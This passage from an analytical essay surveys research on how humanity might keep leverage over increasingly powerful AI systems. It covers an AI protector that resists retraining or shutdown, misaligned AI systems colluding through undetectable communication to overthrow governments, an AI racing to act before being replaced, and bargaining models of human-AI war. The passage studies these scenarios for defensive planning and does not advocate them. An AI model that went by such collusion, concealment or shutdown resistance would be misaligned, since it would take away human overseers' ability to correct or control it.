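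The refusal binds the United States only if no American government can get around it. The AI would have to keep refusing even if a president tried to retrain it, switch it off, replace it with a stronger model or bomb its data centres. In effect, the United States would be handing over military and political power for good, which Forethought admits might seem insane to Americans. Other countries would find it very hard to verify that the refusal would hold. They would need to know not only how the AI was trained, but also that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower it. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

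METR's findings make the proposal even riskier, because the features that would stop a president from breaking the promise would also stop anyone from correcting a mistake in the AI's training. Forethought expects governments to hand over control gradually, with no clear moment at which people could no longer take it back. Humanity could therefore end up with a permanent protector before anyone had established that it was a good one.

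Some of Forethought's other ideas are easier to reverse. Middle powers could demand to see the rules that the American government's AI systems follow, and press for military AI that obeys international law. They could threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States cut off their access to the best AI. Later they might ask for switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke its word. Their leverage depends on the United States still needing them, so it shrinks the longer they wait, as does humans' leverage over AIs. A switch on a data centre could restrain an AI as well as a government, but only until the AI found a way to disable it.

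### Taking sides between AI powers

If AI powers were rivals, humans might make themselves valuable by helping to decide which side prevails. Today their support could be decisive, since no AI system can expand without chips and electricity that humans supply. If AI systems produced all their own chips and electricity, humans would add too little to either side to change the result.

The rival AI powers might also reach a settlement with each other that harms humans. When Britain made peace with the United States in 1783, it gave up a huge area south of the Great Lakes where many of its Native allies lived, and the treaty did not mention them. Britain later granted land in Canada to some of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, who had fought for it, but this replaced only part of what they had lost. Great powers find such settlements attractive because they can offer each other things that belong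 to someone else.

AI systems with different goals could reach a similar agreement, even before any of them was strong enough to take power alone. They might communicate in ways people could not detect, overthrow human governments together and divide the gains. Different developers and training histories would not prevent this if all the systems were misaligned.

A plot of this kind gives each member a reason to betray it. Suppose three AI systems have an 80 per cent chance of seizing resources worth 90, to be split equally. Each expects 24 if it trusts the other two to share. If it thinks there is only a 70 per cent chance that they will, it expects 16.8 and would do better to expose the plot for a guaranteed reward of 20. It takes only one of the three to expose the plot. Humans can make explicit offers backed by courts that humans have reasons to uphold, whereas the plotters must trust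 systems that are already lying and breaking the law. Revolutionaries have often turned on one another because of similar distrust.

But AIs that plot together may not need to trust each other if they can arrange for each to hold some weapons or computing power afterwards. People might also be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth, especially if the evidence was too technical for them to follow. An AI that wanted only a modest amount of resources might accept a modest reward, but one that wanted as much of the universe as possible would turn it down. Governments may also never offer a reward. The reply to the collusion argument therefore identifies a chance for humans, but one they would have to prepare for while they still had something to offer.

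Humans can prepare for a transfer of power to AIs partly by hedging. A government could buy AI for its army, police and power grid from several developers, and keep local security forces out of any single chain of command, so that no one system could disable everything at once. This would cost more and might slow a country down in a race with its rivals, so it is easy to put off. Hedging after a transfer of power would be much harder, because people would have to offer each AI something it wanted and could not get from another AI. The Vassal's Wager has the same weakness once the race is over.

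### Bargaining in the shadow of a war

Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war to study whether humans could deter an attack. An AI and humanity dispute a stock of resources. If they fight, the AI wins with probability p and the war destroys a fraction d of the resources. The AI expects to get p(1 − d) from a war, so it will accept any larger share. Humanity expects (1 − p)(1 − d), so it will give up any share smaller than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, any deal that gives the AI between 40 and 60 per cent is better for both than fighting.

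The model covers AI systems about as powerful as humanity, and Goldstein sees two main reasons why bargaining between humans and such an AI might fail. One is that they may disagree about who would win a conflict. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent, it will demand at least 56 per cent of the resources. If humans put the AI's chance at 30 per cent, they will offer it at most 44 per cent. In this example, no deal is possible once the two estimates differ by more than 25 percentage points.

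Humans and AI powers are quite likely to disagree widely about who would win a war between them, because nobody has fought one before and AI systems' test scores do not translate into odds of victory. The two sides may also interpret the same evidence differently, and each has reason to bluff. Some human leaders may see no need to bargain because they assume that AI systems will always obey. Small states have sometimes benefited when a great power misjudged them, but a misjudgement that starts a war can kill a great many people even if the small state wins.

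The other problem is that AI systems are getting stronger. Suppose there are two periods, each with resources worth 1. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the resources, and the winner would keep the rest in both periods. Humanity has a 90 per cent chance of winning now, but the AI will have a 95 per cent chance later. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.44, to humanity. The AI could offer humanity everything in the first period, but in the second it would accept no less than the 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, it could expect from war. That would leave humanity at most 0.24 in the second period and 1.24 in total, so it does better to fight now. If the AI's chance would rise only to 30 per cent, humanity could get up to 1.76 without a war, which is more than it could expect from fighting.

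An AI that expects its developers to replace it with a newer model can face the same pressure. Its strength is temporary, so it may decide to act quickly. Some obvious compromises are also unstable. Letting humans keep an off-switch weakens the AI, and letting the AI improve itself weakens humans, so either deal changes what each side can demand in the next one.

Goldstein therefore recommends limiting how fast AI systems improve and how far they can improve one another. But in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was low. It also considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models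 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this risk.

Still, humans are building the rising power themselves, an advantage no small state has had over a rising neighbour. They can stop training new systems or switch existing ones off, which would do far less damage than a war. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training in 2026 after a series of misalignment incidents. It is much harder to get every developer and government to slow down at the same time.

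Once power had passed to AI, its probability of winning a war, p, would be close to 1, and people could bargain only for what the war would destroy. If the AI was certain to win and expected to lose 2 per cent of its resources in the fighting, it would leave humans at most 2 per cent. Housing everyone at the population density of Bangladesh would take more than 4 per cent of the world's land, and farming now uses about a third of the world's land. Goldstein excludes AI systems this powerful from the analysis, comparing them to people who step on anthills.

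Human resolve would not make up for the difference in strength, because an AI power would have no conscripts or voters to wear down. Germs and poison gas would not harm it either. People could still sabotage cables and power plants, but AI systems able to defend and repair them could wait a very long time for the sabotage to stop.

### Hiding, neutrality and deference

A few isolated communities might survive by hiding from AI powers that did not want their land, but eight billion people could not.

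Neutrality depends on boundaries that both sides recognise. In human wars, armies can stop at a coast or a border, and they can distinguish soldiers from civilians. Each side has cities and civilians of its own, so it can expect the other to retaliate in the same way. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and that many data centres are in or near human cities. Two AI powers at war might therefore destroy a neutral city to reach the computers inside it. Governments could reduce this danger now by building data centres far from where people live. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or publishing a "price list" that matches each human city with a group of computers that humans would destroy in return. The list would not deter an AI that could protect its computers.

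Deference has better prospects than protectors or law if an AI power wants something that people can give up without losing self-rule. The most likely demand would concern new AI systems, because otherwise harmless humans could still be dangerous if they could build a rival. Korea was similarly dangerous to the Manchus while it was allied with the Ming. An AI power might let people keep their parliaments, schools and religions provided it controlled all advanced computing. Many people might accept this, but like Korea under the Qing, they would have no way to make the stronger side keep to the arrangement.

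The table gives a rough judgement of each strategy. "Today" means while people still control the chips, the electricity and the weapons.

| Strategy | What it needs | Today | After power has passed | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | AI powers with no use for the place | Of little use, since people and AI share cities and power grids | Possible for a few remote groups | Demand for land and energy everywhere |
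| Neutrality | Boundaries that both sides recognise | People could prepare them by moving data centres away from cities | Doubtful | AI powers with nothing of their own to spare in return |
| Indispensability | Work that AI cannot replace | Strong | Fades as robots improve | Machines that can do the work, or control over the few people still needed |
| Bandwagoning | A winner that goes on sparing its allies | Moderate, because people can supply chips and power to one side | Weak | A complete victory |
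| Hedging | Rivals that each want human support | Strong, if governments buy from several developers | Weak | Collusion between AI systems, or a single dominant one |
| Shelter | A protector that truly wants to defend people | Unproven | Good if training worked, disastrous if it did not | Misalignment that nobody detected |
| Deference | Demands that leave self-rule intact | Not yet needed | Possible, but with no way to enforce the terms | An AI power that wants the land itself |
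| Binding and transcending | Rules that the strong need among themselves | Strong where human courts can enforce them | Weak to moderate | An agreement among AI systems to exclude humans |
| Costly resistance | Losses that the attacker minds | Strong, because people can stop training and cut the power | Very weak | Power plants, chip factories and defences that AI systems run themselves |
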